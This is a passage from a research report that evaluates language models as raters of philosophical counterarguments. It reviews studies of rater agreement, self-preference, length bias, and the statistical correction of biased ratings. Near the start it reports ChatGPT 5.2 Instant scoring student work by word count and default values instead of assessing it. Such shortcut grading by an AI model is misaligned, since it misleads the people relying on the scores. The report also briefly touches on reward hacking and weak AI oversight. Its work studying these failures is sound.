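| Second student review | 4.74 | 4.29 | 4.29 | 4.03 | 4.51 | 4.09 | 0.83 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 Instant | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.83 | 4.00 | 3.00 | 2.94 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 3 Thinking | 5.00 | 4.80 | 4.20 | 4.63 | 4.83 | 4.74 | 0.33 |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 4.89 | 4.89 | 5.00 | 4.83 | 4.77 | 4.49 | 0.17 |

The statistic seems to compare six summary scores per rater, not the 210 scores that each rater gave. The first student reviews have a perfect 1 even though their averages differ from the teacher's, which would be impossible if the statistic compared the scores for each submission. The reported values are also all multiples of one sixth, and there are six criteria. Rounding each average to a whole number and counting the criteria on which a rater matches the teacher gives every published value except LLaMA's, which also fits if its 4.486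 for references is rounded up to 5.

A rater can have reasonable averages without distinguishing between texts. According to ChatGPT 5.2 Instant's comment on its ratings, it scored content by word count, scored references by looking for publication years or links, and used neutral default values for the rest. Its averages were exactly 4 for focus, logic and style and exactly 3 for correctness, which is consistent with giving every submission the same scores on those criteria. Yet its reported agreement is the same as that of Gemini 3 Thinking, which commented on the content of individual submissions.

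Adewumi and colleagues gave the ChatGPT models all the submissions in one compressed file and asked for a spreadsheet, which may have encouraged this shortcut. A prompt that contains a single counterargument and asks for reasoning first makes the shortcut less likely. The study is therefore weak evidence for or against model raters. Its main lesson for LMCA is that researchers should compare the ratings of each counterargument before averaging any.

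### Comparing new items with ones that people have rated

Model raters did worst in a study of critical questions, which are questions that could expose a weakness in an argument. If somebody argues that sunscreen is unnecessary in May because Dr Smith says so, one critical question is whether Dr Smith is an expert in skin care. For *Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation*, Calvo Figueras and Agerri (2025) collected 220 passages from political debates and online discussions, with about 22 questions for each. Journalists who specialise in misinformation labelled the questions useful, unhelpful or invalid.

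Two models then wrote new questions about the 34 passages in the test set, and the researchers tried two ways of rating these questions. In direct labelling, a model read the passage, the new question and the definitions of the three labels, and chose a label. In matching, a model searched the existing questions for one that asked for the same information, and the new question was given the same label that humans had given the existing one. If the model found no match, the new question was left unrated.

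The researchers measured agreement using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The journalists' agreement with each other was 0.54. Direct labelling did not exceed 0.1 with any model, while matching by Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 0.57.

The 0.57 overstates how well matching works, because it compares the model's matches with a person's matches to the same references. About 35 per cent of the new questions had no match. Claude's kappa against a full set of human labels was only 0.28. It rose to 0.41 after the researchers added 1,326 questions that people had rated for a related competition, for an average of about 69 references per passage. A simple measure of text similarity did slightly better, at 0.48.

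In both matching and LMCA's method, the prompt includes human-judged items about the same text. The matching results suggest that such items can help a model that would otherwise rate badly. But a matcher only has to recognise that two questions are equivalent, while LMCA's model rater has to judge an argument that may resemble none of its examples. LMCA also has far too few rated counterarguments per position to match most new ones.

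A match is also less informative for a counterargument than for a question. Two questions that ask for the same information are about equally useful, but if two counterarguments raise the same objection and only one explains it correctly, they can deserve very different ratings. The high agreement from matching therefore should not carry over to LMCA, except perhaps for new counterarguments that closely repeat an example.

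Results were discouraging in both studies that tried ordinary rated examples. Calvo Figueras and Agerri added examples of each kind of question to the direct-labelling prompt and report that this barely changed its performance. Fine-tuning the models for the task did not help much either. In Dhole and colleagues' experiment, five examples reduced GPT-4o's alpha from 0.48 to 0.45 for overall quality and from 0.53 to 0.18 for global sufficiency.

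These two negative results suggest that not every rated example will help. They don't show that LMCA's examples are unhelpful, because those examples show how an expert read the position in question, which general examples of useful and invalid questions can't do. The models tested are also old by now, and a newer one may make better use of examples. Still, the results are a good reason to run the test with and without examples before relying on the examples.

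The critical-question study also shows how much a ranking of models can depend on the rater. Calvo Figueras and Agerri had eleven models write questions and scored each model by the percentage of its questions that were useful.

| Generator | Matching by text similarity | Matching by Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Matching by Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 57.7 | 47.2 | 51.0 |
| GPT-4o | 52.3 | 52.9 | 55.9 |
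| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 56.2 | 50.3 | 63.4 |

A different one of the eleven generators scores highest in each column, although every rater used the same human labels. Some of the gaps are within the margins of error, which are mostly between 1 and 5 points, but the gap of more than 12 points between Claude and Qwen in the last column is too large for that. The gap between them is much smaller in the other two columns, and Qwen scores higher in one of them. A model rater in LMCA has more freedom than a matcher, so the choice of rater could affect the ranking at least as much.

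### Arguments with planted errors

Researchers can also test a rater without collecting human ratings, by adding known errors to a text and checking whether its score falls. Dhole and colleagues started with expert-written arguments from ProCon.org, a website that presents both sides of public debates, and the documents those arguments cite. They had GPT-4o replace some sentences in the arguments with ones that contradicted both the original and its source. One example in the instructions took a sentence about Einstein and relativity and added that he also discovered the structure of DNA.

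The researchers changed 5 or 20 sentences in arguments that averaged 32 sentences. Model raters then scored how well each argument agreed with its sources. The table gives average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, for three of the seven prompts.

| Prompt | No changes | 5 false sentences | 20 false sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| One direct score | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.19 |
| A fixed list of criteria | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
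| A score for each document, along with 15 ratings of argument quality | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.73 |

All the scores fell as the number of errors rose, but with the last prompt, making about one sentence in six false reduced the score by only 0.04. Scores from that same prompt had agreed best with people's ratings of the quality of the 25 longer arguments. A rater can evidently agree with people fairly well and still hardly penalise serious errors, so LMCA's raters need to be tested both for agreement with people and for sensitivity to errors.

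Dhole and colleagues conclude that model raters can't reliably distinguish finer degrees of error. This is worrying for LMCA, where one wrong step can ruin a counterargument. Their raters also had an easier task in one respect, because they could compare each sentence with a document. A rater for LMCA may have to judge whether a premise about somebody's beliefs contains no "ought", which no document can show.

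The design would still work for conceptual arguments. Researchers could take counterarguments that experts rated near 1, change one step so that the reasoning fails, and see whether the model's rating drops. The two replies about Aunt Dahlia are almost such a pair, and Claude Opus 4's rating of 0.9 for the failed one is the kind of mistake this test would find. An expert would have to confirm that each change breaks the argument, but that is quicker than rating a new text. Planted errors may be more obvious than the ones generators make, so a rater could pass the test and still miss subtle mistakes.

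### Agreement between two model raters

*Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert, 2026) is the closest of these studies to LMCA in subject matter, but it has the least human rating. The researchers gave nine models 200 moral dilemmas with no agreed answer. Each model reached a verdict and then answered critical questions about its argument. The researchers tested the reasoning before the verdict separately from the justification that the model presented with it.

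Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 rated these defences, using a three-level scale to score whether the claims were acceptable, were relevant, and gave sufficient grounds for the conclusion. They also scored each defence as a whole, including whether the model that wrote it kept to a stable position. This rubric is much closer to LMCA's than a persuasiveness rubric is, because it measures how well the reasons support the conclusion.

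The two raters agreed on whether a defence failed, meaning that it got the lowest score on at least one criterion, in 89.6 per cent of 3,389 defences. A person reviewed the 352 disagreements. Henselmans and colleagues take this agreement as evidence that the measure does not depend on the quirks of one rater.

The rate of agreement is less impressive than it looks because only 18.2 per cent of the defences failed. If each rater had failed that share at random, they would still have agreed about 70 per cent of the time. The figures also imply that the raters agreed on only 43 to 64 per cent of the defences in which at least one of them found a failure, depending on how the reviewer settled the disagreements.

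The raters agreed most about models that rarely failed. They never disagreed about Qwen 3.6 Plus, which failed about 3 per cent of the time. They disagreed on 29 per cent of the defences by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 30 per cent of those by Llama 3.3, and these two models accounted for about two thirds of all failures. Formatting problems in Llama's answers explain some of the disagreements about its defences.

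Even much higher agreement would not show that the ratings were accurate. If two raters made mistakes independently and equally often, agreement of 89.6 per cent would mean that each was right about 94.5 per cent of the time. But model raters are trained on similar text and given the same rubric, so they may well make the same mistakes. If another model had also given the failed reply about Aunt Dahlia a 0.9, the two would have agreed perfectly on a wrong rating.

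Reviewing only the disagreements can't reveal such shared mistakes, because the reviewer never saw a defence that both raters wrongly passed. Emery Cooper's checks of her own LMCA ratings left a similar gap. In both cases, checking a random sample of the ratings that agreed would show how often they were wrong.

A second model rater could still save experts time on new counterarguments. An expert could first check the counterarguments on which the two models' ratings differ widely, since those ratings are probably unreliable. The expert would also have to check some on which the models agree, to estimate how many of those ratings are wrong.

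## Biases of model raters

A model rater's errors can be random or systematic. Random errors raise some ratings and lower others, so they tend to cancel out when ratings are averaged. A systematic error, or bias, shifts the ratings of one kind of text in the same direction, so it distorts a comparison between generators whenever one writes more of that kind of text than another.

Rating more counterarguments reduces the random error in a comparison of two generators, but not the error from a rater's bias towards a style. Suppose a rater's random errors have a standard deviation of 0.2, and each generator writes one counterargument to each of LMCA's 560 positions. The typical random error in the difference between their average ratings is √2 × 0.2 / √560, or about 0.012. Suppose the rater also adds 0.10 to every text in a polished, confident style. If 80 per cent of the first generator's texts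 have that style and 20 per cent of the second's do, the bias raises the first generator's average relative to the second's by 0.10 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.06, which is five times the random error.

### High ratings for weak model-written texts

The most direct evidence of bias on LMCA comes from *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*. In one held-out part of the dataset, the researchers selected the counterarguments that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower and compared how Qwen 3.6-27B rated them before and after fine-tuning on other expert ratings.

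| Author of the weak text | Texts | Average rating before training | Rated 0.9 or more before training | Rated 0.9 or more after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model | 58 | 0.72 | 29% | 0% |
| A person | 42 | 0.62 | 10% | 0% |

The percentages correspond to about 17 model-written texts and 4 human-written ones. Chance alone would seldom produce a gap of about 20 points, but the margin of error is roughly 15 points either way.

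Authorship explains only a small part of the inflation. The expert gave none of these texts more than 0.1, so the untrained model overrated the human-written ones by at least 0.52 on average and the model-written ones by at least 0.62. Most of the inflation came from leniency towards bad arguments, whoever wrote them, which makes a bad generator look closer to a good one than it is. The extra 0.10 for model-written texts could help a generator whose bad arguments look the most professional.

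One explanation the post gives for the gap is that the untrained model treated fluency and confidence as signs of quality. Another is that LMCA's team used model raters to help select the model-written texts, although not to fool Qwen 3.6-27B in particular. Testing on weak model-written counterarguments chosen without any model's help would show how much of the gap remains.

### Rating without written reasoning

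The researchers trained the model to rate a counterargument in a single forward pass, which means running the prompt through the network once and reading off the probabilities of the next token. They did not train it to reason its way to better ratings because that would have required good examples of reasoning. LMCA has few comments from its experts, and explaining a rating is much more work than giving one.

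The prompt asks for one digit from 0 to 9. If *p*ₖ is the model's probability for the digit *k*, rescaled so that the ten probabilities add up to 1, the rating is the expected digit:

*m* = 0 × *p*₀ + 1 × *p*₁ + … + 9 × *p*₉

For example, a model might put a probability of 0.5 on 7, 0.3 on 8 and 0.2 on 2. The expected digit is 3.5 + 2.4 + 0.4 = 6.3, or 0.7 on the usual scale if 9 stands for 1. The same prompt always gives the same result, so there is no need to average several runs. However, the model can't reason before it rates, and leaving out the reasoning had raised the ranking error slightly for Qwen and more for Claude Opus 4.8.

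The obvious way to train such a rater, penalising the distance between the expected digit and the expert's rating, can reward the wrong distribution over digits. If the expert's rating is 0.5, the model can match it by putting half its probability on 0 and half on 9. It would then treat the counterargument as either worthless or perfect, although the expert thought it was middling.

The researchers avoided this by giving the model a whole distribution to match. The target is a bell curve (a Gaussian) over the ten digits, centred on the expert's rating *e*, and the training minimises the cross-entropy between the target *q* and the model's probabilities:

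*q*ₖ ∝ exp(−(*k* − *e*)² / 2σ²), loss = −Σ *q*ₖ log *p*ₖ

Here *e* is on the scale of the digits and σ sets the width of the curve. With a σ of 1 and an expert rating of 0.5 (4.5 on that scale), the target puts about 35 per cent of the probability on each of 4 and 5, 13 per cent on each of 3 and 6, and very little on the rest. A model that put all its probability on 0 and 9 would have a very large loss.

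### What the training achieved

The researchers split the data into training and test sets in five ways and trained the model separately on each training set. The ranking error on the test set fell every time. On average, training closed about half the gap between the original model and Opus 4.8, and the trained model often did as well as Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older Anthropic model.

The trained model also became better at ranking counterarguments, so lowering all its ratings would not fully explain the 0 per cent in the table. That could have stopped it from giving weak texts 0.9, but would have left the ranking error unchanged.

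The trained model could have gained its advantage over the original model by marking down anything that looked model-written, since such texts in LMCA are disproportionately weak. To test for this, the researchers had both models rate reworded versions of the counterarguments, and the trained model kept its advantage. It therefore can't have relied only on the exact wording of the texts it was trained on.

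The rewording also raises a problem for the first explanation of the inflated ratings. Even before training, the model rated the reworded texts almost the same as the originals. If particular phrases had caused the high ratings, changing them should have changed the ratings. A general impression of fluency could still have caused them, though, especially if the reworded texts were just as fluent.

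Translation into Mandarin changes the wording more thoroughly. Here the trained model did worse than the original on two of the five splits. The researchers suspected that three passes through the training data (epochs) were too few, so they trained one split's model for twelve. The ranking errors for that split are below.

| Length of training | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1106 | 0.0980 |
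| 3 epochs | 0.0758 | 0.0835 |
| 12 epochs | 0.0532 | 0.0547 |

Longer training cut the error by about 52 per cent in English and 44 per cent in Mandarin, even though the model learned from only 262 counterarguments instead of 343. This is good evidence that most of what it learned doesn't depend on English phrasing. However, the result comes from only one split, and the model could still be using cues that remain after translation, such as a tidy structure or a habit of making generic points. According to the post, a model could also rely on superficial features that rewording leaves intact.

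Researchers could check more directly whether the trained model has learned only who tends to write badly. They could calculate the ranking error just for pairs in which a model wrote both counterarguments, where recognising model-written text doesn't help. If the trained model is much better than the original on these pairs too, it has learned more than that.

Fine-tuning has practical limits as a remedy. It requires access to the model's weights, so many of the strongest models can't be fine-tuned unless their developers offer it as a service. New generators may also produce kinds of weak arguments that the training data didn't include. And training a generator to score well would reinforce arguments that exploit the rater's remaining errors.

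### Whether models favour their own texts

If the same model writes and rates a counterargument, it may give itself too high a rating. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found early evidence of this in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. They had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 summarise news articles and then judge summaries written by themselves, each other and people. When the models chose between two summaries, they favoured their own. When they rated one summary at a time from 1 to 5, as LMCA's raters do, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 still showed signs of self-preference, but Llama 2 rated summaries from every source similarly.

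The researchers suspected that models favour their own texts because they recognise them. GPT-4 picked out its own summary from a pair 73.5 per cent of the time, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 reached over 90 per cent after fine-tuning on 500 examples. The better a model became at recognising its summaries, the more it favoured them. When the researchers swapped the labels showing which model wrote each summary, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 favoured the summary labelled as their own on one of two sets of articles. A prompt for a model rater should therefore never mention who wrote the counterargument.

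However, a model may prefer its own text because the text is better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, separated deserved from undeserved self-preference by using questions with known answers in mathematics, general knowledge and programming. Eleven models compared their own answers with those of seven other models. Each model judged every pair twice, with the answers swapped, to cancel any effect of order.

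When strong models preferred their own answers, those answers were usually better. When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer to a mathematics problem over another, and exactly one of the two was right, its own was right about 97 per cent of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86 per cent of the time. In such cases, stronger models were generally more likely than weaker ones to choose their own answer, at least in mathematics and general knowledge.

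These two figures are compatible because strong models are seldom wrong. Suppose a model compares its own answer with a competitor's on 100 problems where only one of the two is right, and its own is right on 95 of them. If it prefers its own answer on all 95 and on four of the other five, then the answer is right in 96 per cent of the cases where it prefers its own, yet it also prefers its own in 80 per cent of the cases where it is wrong. We should expect models to make more mistakes than that on LMCA, since the average counterargument is far from a refutation.

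### How much of this is really about the self

A model that gets a question wrong may also be bad at judging answers to it, whoever wrote them. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues tested this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026), using questions on which the rater and another model had both given worse answers than a reference answer. They measured how likely the rater was to choose its own bad answer over the reference and how likely it was to choose the other model's, and counted only the difference as self-preference.

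The table gives some of their results. A negative difference means the rater was more likely to choose the other model's bad answer than its own.

| Rater | Task | Chance of choosing its own worse answer | Difference from another model's worse answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Mathematics | 48.1% | −1.5 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Mathematics | 54.1% | +20.0 points |
| Llama 3.3-70B | Mathematics | 21.4% | −3.8 points |
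| Llama 3.3-70B | General knowledge | 65.4% | +23.3 points |
| GPT-4 | News summaries | 47.2% | −22.8 points |

Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4 per cent of the apparent self-preference remained after this correction. GPT-4's apparent favouritism towards its own summaries, the best-known early result, disappeared entirely. (GPT-5 decided which summaries were worse, so that result depends partly on GPT-5's taste.)

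Caution is still warranted with LMCA. The correction removed about 89 per cent of the apparent bias in mathematics and programming, but only about 68 per cent on questions that test truthfulness and 79 per cent on open-ended instructions. Conceptual arguments are more like the open-ended instructions. Larger models also tended to retain more of the bias, although the 20-point figure for Qwen2.5-72B in mathematics comes from only 20 problems.

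Model raters can favour their own or related models' answers even when they follow a rubric. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) examines raters that check answers to health questions against written criteria. Models from Google's Gemma family tended to overrate one another, and the small Gemma-4B overrated itself by nearly 11 points, while Meta's Llama models showed no strong preference for themselves or their family. The bias was comparatively low for criteria about following instructions, which are easier to verify. By analogy, it should have fairly little effect on LMCA's single-issue rating and the most effect on its strength rating, which needs the most judgement.

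Reasoning before the verdict may reduce a model's preference for its own texts, but the evidence is mixed. Chen and colleagues found that reasoning made models less likely to choose their own wrong answers, and that longer reasoning helped more. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the comparison with their correction, the benefit was inconsistent, and some Qwen models showed more self-preference with reasoning than without. LMCA's raters may therefore favour their own texts even though they reason first.

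### Preference for similar models

The simplest remedy is to use a different model as the rater. This removes self-preference in the narrow sense, but a rater may also favour models that resemble it. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how often two models give the same answers to multiple-choice questions, beyond what their accuracy alone would produce:

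κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

For example, take two models that each answer half of a set of four-option questions correctly. If they were independent, both would be right on 0.5 × 0.5 = 25 per cent of the questions. Both would be wrong with the same wrong option on 0.5 × 0.5 × 1/3, or about 8 per cent. The expected agreement is therefore 0.33. If they actually agree on 60 per cent, κ is (0.60 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or 0.40. (The full measure uses the probability that each model assigns to every option rather than only its top choice.)

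Nine models judged whether 39 models' free-text answers to 8,707 questions were right, without seeing the correct answers. Judges accepted more answers from models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and acceptance. Some of this correlation reflects accuracy, since capable judges resemble capable models. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65 for every judge.

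In one case, Qwen2.5-72B, acting as a judge, accepted more answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B (71 per cent) than from Llama-3.1-70B (67 per cent), although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51 per cent against 41 per cent).

This can happen even if the judge cannot recognise models similar to itself. Without the correct answer, it can only rely on its own, so it accepts the mistakes it would make itself, and similar models make more of those. Goel and colleagues do not claim to have shown that similarity causes the higher scores, but this mechanism would explain much of the pattern.

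The same could happen with conceptual arguments. A rater that treats a report of somebody's moral belief as already containing an "ought" will accept the failed reply about Aunt Dahlia from any generator. A generator that makes the same mistake will write such replies more often, so the rater's error will raise its scores more.

Roytburg and colleagues found a small amount of self-preference after applying a correction that compares the rater's own mistakes with other models' mistakes on the same questions. If the other models made similar mistakes, a preference for those mistakes would raise both sides of the comparison and cancel out. The correction isolates the rater's preference for its own output, so it cannot show that the rater treats other models equally.

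Using several raters from different developers would help if their errors were independent. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers, and found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes. If the trend continues, a panel of today's best models will protect against errors less than the same number of independent raters would. Those 130 models are now old and the questions had known answers, so the finding may not hold for philosophy. It is still a good reason not to treat agreement within a panel as proof.

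Choosing an accurate rater also conflicts with choosing an independent one. Chen and colleagues found that models that answer questions well also tend to judge answers well, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90 on their three tasks. The best rater is therefore likely to be one of the best generators, or closely related to one. Replacing it with a weaker model may reduce favouritism but increase ordinary mistakes.

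### Detecting favouritism between raters and generators

If two models both write and rate counterarguments, their ratings can reveal self-preference even when nobody knows the true quality of the texts. The numbers below are invented.

| | Texts by model A | Texts by model B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated by A | 0.60 | 0.50 | +0.10 |
| Rated by B | 0.45 | 0.50 | −0.05 |

If neither rater favoured its own texts, the gap between the scores for the two sets should be about the same for both raters, even if one were more generous overall. Here the gaps differ by 0.15, so the raters' biases towards their own texts add up to 0.15. The table can't show how much of that comes from each rater, and it could all come from A or all from B. Finding out would require expert ratings of a sample from each generator.

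Averaging several raters while leaving out each model's ratings of its own texts can introduce a new error. Suppose three models write equally good counterarguments, and as raters they give average ratings of 0.40, 0.50 and 0.60. The strictest model's texts are rated only by the two more generous models and average 0.55, while the most generous model's texts average 0.45, a gap due entirely to who did the rating. To avoid this, researchers should first adjust the raters to a common scale, and LMCA's expert-rated counterarguments are well suited for that.

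Another way to measure self-preference is to compare a model's ratings of its own texts with ratings from models that wrote none of the texts. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) does this with GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-1.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3 as the neutral judges, and finds that both the style of a response and the data used to train the judge influence self-preference. Changing either can reduce the bias. The comparison needs no human ratings, but it assumes that the neutral judges are fair. If they resemble one of the models that wrote the texts, the comparison could hide a bias or show one that isn't there.

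### Length and confident style

A rater has a length bias if it gives extra credit for words that add nothing to the argument. In an extreme example from the study by Adewumi and colleagues, a ChatGPT model scored students' content by word count. A longer counterargument can still deserve a higher rating, because it has room to explain its objection.

LMCA could hide a bias toward long texts. The long counterarguments by Cooper and colleagues are almost always strong, so a rater that rated texts higher for being long would agree with the expert on many of them, which would raise its score. If a generator then padded every text to the length of those careful human ones, the same rater would give poor arguments high ratings.

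Short replies can also get inflated ratings. The failed reply about Aunt Dahlia has only two sentences, and Claude Opus 4 praised it as concise, clear, precise and focused, and called it "devastating". The reply is clear and focused, but it is wrong. A false claim may be more likely to mislead a rater when it is stated clearly than when it is vague, because the rater has nothing to puzzle over.

Chen and colleagues cite a common correction for length, which uses regression to estimate how much of a judge's preference depends on length and then removes that part. For LMCA, removing the whole relationship between length and ratings would be a mistake, since some longer counterarguments really are better. Researchers should instead measure how the rater's error, its rating minus the expert's, changes with length. If the error tends to rise by 0.05 for every extra 100 words, a generator whose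 counterarguments are 300 words longer than another's gains an unfair advantage of about 0.15. Researchers should estimate this relationship from model-written counterarguments, because it is probably different in human-written ones.

Setting a word limit for every generator is simpler, and *Beyond the Surface* limits length for this reason. But a strict limit changes the task, because some positions in LMCA are long essays and a good objection to one may need several paragraphs. It would also favor generators that write concisely over those that reason well but need more space.

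Under the rubric, changes such as a more confident tone or an added appeal to authority should not affect an argument's strength, which makes some biases of style unusually easy to test. Researchers could edit a few hundred counterarguments in these ways and see whether the model's strength ratings change. They would not need new expert ratings, but someone would have to check that each edit made only the intended change.

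The ratings barely changed in the rewording experiment with Qwen 3.6-27B, which is encouraging. But the experiment tested general rewording, which would reveal a bias towards confidence only if it made the arguments sound more or less confident. It also used single-step ratings, whereas a rater that writes out its reasoning might identify an unsupported boast or might repeat it as a reason for a high rating.

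### The rater's own view of the question

A rater may also give too much credit to counterarguments whose conclusion it accepts. The rubric is meant to prevent this by having the rater judge how much the counterargument would change the mind of someone who had found the position compelling. This is hard for a rater that finds the position absurd, because it has to ignore its own reasons for rejecting the position when judging whether the counterargument works.

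The clearest evidence comes from questions with correct answers, where the judges that Goel and colleagues tested accepted answers that matched their own beliefs, right or wrong. A model with a firm opinion about personal identity could likewise favor counterarguments that support it. This bias is harder to detect in philosophy because there is no correct answer to check the model's ratings against, only the ratings of an expert who may also hold an opinion.

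Newer models may still have such a bias despite the general improvement that Cooper and colleagues found, because a model can improve on average and still be unreliable on a few topics. A consistent error on, say, ten positions would hardly change an average over LMCA.

Claude Opus 4's mistake about Aunt Dahlia may involve something similar. It described hidden normative content as "a well-known fallacy in attempts to bridge the is-ought gap" without checking whether the first premise contained any. The model seems to have approved the objection because it recognised it as a type that is often right. One case is not enough to conclude that models favour orthodox philosophy, especially since the correct reply reaches the same orthodox conclusion.

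Researchers could test whether a model's opinion of a position affects its ratings of counterarguments by asking it, in a separate prompt, how likely the position is to be true. Its opinion probably does affect its ratings if it rates counterarguments higher than the expert does mainly when it rejects the position. Researchers should make this comparison with the expert because good counterarguments are more common against false positions, so even an unbiased model's ratings could correlate with its opinion.

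Another test uses positions on both sides of a question. LMCA already includes the position that lack of money doesn't reduce freedom. An expert could write an objection to the opposite view that they rate as highly as an objection to this one. A fair rater would give the two objections about the same rating. The test works best when both objections use similar reasoning, such as an appeal to intuition, so that only the conclusion differs.

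Rated examples offer some protection against a rater's bias towards conclusions it agrees with if they include a strong counterargument to a position the rater favours, or a weak counterargument to a position it rejects. These examples show that the expert judged the quality of the argument separately from its conclusion. But examples can also bias the rater towards giving the same scores as the examples, and most positions have too few examples to include both kinds.

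### Biases of the expert raters

The experts whose ratings serve as the standard may share some of these biases. They could often tell when a model had written a text, and Cooper and colleagues note that some early ratings were not blind, because the rating tool displayed the source and descriptive tags until the team hid them.

An expert who has read hundreds of poor model-written counterarguments may expect the next one to be poor and look harder for its faults. If so, some of the difference between Qwen 3.6-27B's ratings and the expert's would be the expert's error. This prejudice can't explain most of the difference, since no plausible prejudice would make an expert rate a counterargument worth 0.72 at 0.1 or lower. But it might explain part of the extra 0.10 by which the untrained model overrated model-written texts.

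Researchers could test whether experts penalise the style of model-written counterarguments by having a person restate some of them in their own words, keeping the argument the same. Each expert would rate only one version of each counterargument. If the restated versions scored higher on average, the experts would be penalising the style. Some models' writing is easier to recognise than others', so this penalty would favour the model that sounded most human. It would do little harm if all the texts came from models and were penalised equally.

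The experts also share intuitions. Three of the five people who rated alongside Emery Cooper co-wrote the 2025 paper, and all were interested enough in these questions to take part. Their agreement shows that someone with a similar background would probably give similar ratings, but not that philosophers from another tradition would. Their hours of discussion cannot show this either, because nobody in the group has a reason to question an assumption they all share.

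Even within this group, Cooper's ratings are sometimes unusual. She rated the correctness of the counterargument about the person born without legs 0.34, while the other three raters gave it 0.90, 0.92 and 0.95. Her overall rating was 0.35, and theirs averaged about 0.73. She apparently didn't share the intuition that the counterargument relies on, so her rating is legitimate but not representative.

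Such leanings also affect fine-tuning, because Cooper rated nearly everything in LMCA and the model learns to predict those ratings. The trained Qwen model could have reduced its error by learning to recognise bad arguments, by learning which intuitions she finds weak, or both.

Caspar Oesterheld's independent ratings of 211 counterarguments could help separate these possibilities. If training brings the model closer to Cooper's ratings but not to Oesterheld's on texts not used in training, the model has mainly learned her leanings. If it moves equally close to both, it has learned something they share, which could be the quality of the arguments or the outlook of two close colleagues. The best check would therefore be a third set of ratings from philosophers who have never worked with either of them.

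## Comparing and training models by these ratings

Suppose two generators each write a counterargument to every position in LMCA, and the model rater gives the first generator the higher average. Three things add up to that lead:

observed difference = true difference + difference in bias + noise

The true difference is the difference that expert ratings of all the texts would show. The difference in bias is how much more the rater overrates one generator's texts than the other's. The noise is what remains of the rater's random errors. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) similarly divides a single score into true quality, bias and noise.

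Rating more texts reduces random error but not bias, such as the earlier example rater's preference for a polished style. If the random error for one text has a standard deviation of 0.25, a generator's average over 560 positions has a standard error of about 0.011, and the difference between two generators has a margin of error of about 0.03.

Suppose the first generator is really worse by 0.02, but the rater's bias favours it by 0.05. Its expected lead in the ratings is 0.03, and a typical 95 per cent interval runs from just above 0 to 0.06. Researchers would conclude that the worse generator is better. If each generator wrote three counterarguments to every position, the interval would narrow to between 0.01 and 0.05, and researchers would be more confident in the wrong conclusion.

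A rater can distort a comparison like this without favouring anyone's style. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, analyse scores that are either success or failure. For LMCA, a counterargument might count as a success if the expert rates it 0.5 or more. Let *b* be the share of a generator's counterarguments that succeed, *p* the share of successes that the rater recognises, and *q* the share of failures that it recognises. Then:

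bias = (1 − *q*)(1 − *b*) − (1 − *p*)*b*

If the rater accepts 90 per cent of successes (*p* = 0.9) and rejects 80 per cent of failures (*q* = 0.8), a generator that succeeds 30 per cent of the time scores 41 per cent, and one that succeeds 80 per cent of the time scores 76 per cent. The rater has the same error rates for both, but the weaker generator produces more failures that the rater can mistake for successes.

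The order can even reverse when the generators are better than the rater. Suppose a rater answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and marks other models by comparing their answers with its own. Two stronger models get the same 80 right. Of the other 20, the first gets 5 right and the second gets 15, so their correct scores are 85 and 95. The rater is wrong on all 20 of those questions and gives credit only for the models' wrong answers, so it scores them 95 and 85.

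Real cases are less extreme. Llama 3-70B answered 79 per cent of a general knowledge test correctly. When it graded ten of the best models of July 2024, their ranking changed a lot but did not fully reverse. LMCA's raters also judge reasons rather than only comparing answers. Still, a rater that can't identify why an objection works may give it a lower rating, and the best generators will write more such objections.

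### Correcting the average with expert ratings

Experts don't have to rate every counterargument to remove the bias from an average. They can rate a random sample from each generator and measure how far the model rater is off:

corrected average = model's average over all texts + average of (expert − model) over the sample

This is a simple case of prediction-powered inference, which combines many machine predictions with a few trusted measurements. In the original version, from *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023), the first average covers only the texts that have no expert rating. In the invented example below, an expert rates 100 of the 560 counterarguments from each generator.

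| | Generator A | Generator B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's average, 560 texts | 0.52 | 0.47 | +0.05 |
| Expert minus model, 100 texts | −0.15 | −0.07 | −0.08 |
| Corrected average | 0.37 | 0.40 | −0.03 |

The model rater overrated both generators, but it overrated A by more, so correcting the averages puts B slightly ahead. That lead is too small to show that B is better. If the gaps between expert and model ratings have a standard deviation of 0.25, each corrected average has a standard error of 0.25 × √(1/100 − 1/560), or 0.023. The margin of error for the difference between the two averages is then about 0.06, twice B's lead.

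An expert needs about 8 to 25 hours to rate a sample of 100 short counterarguments from one generator. To reduce the margin to 0.03, the expert would have to rate about 275 of each generator's counterarguments, or nearly half.

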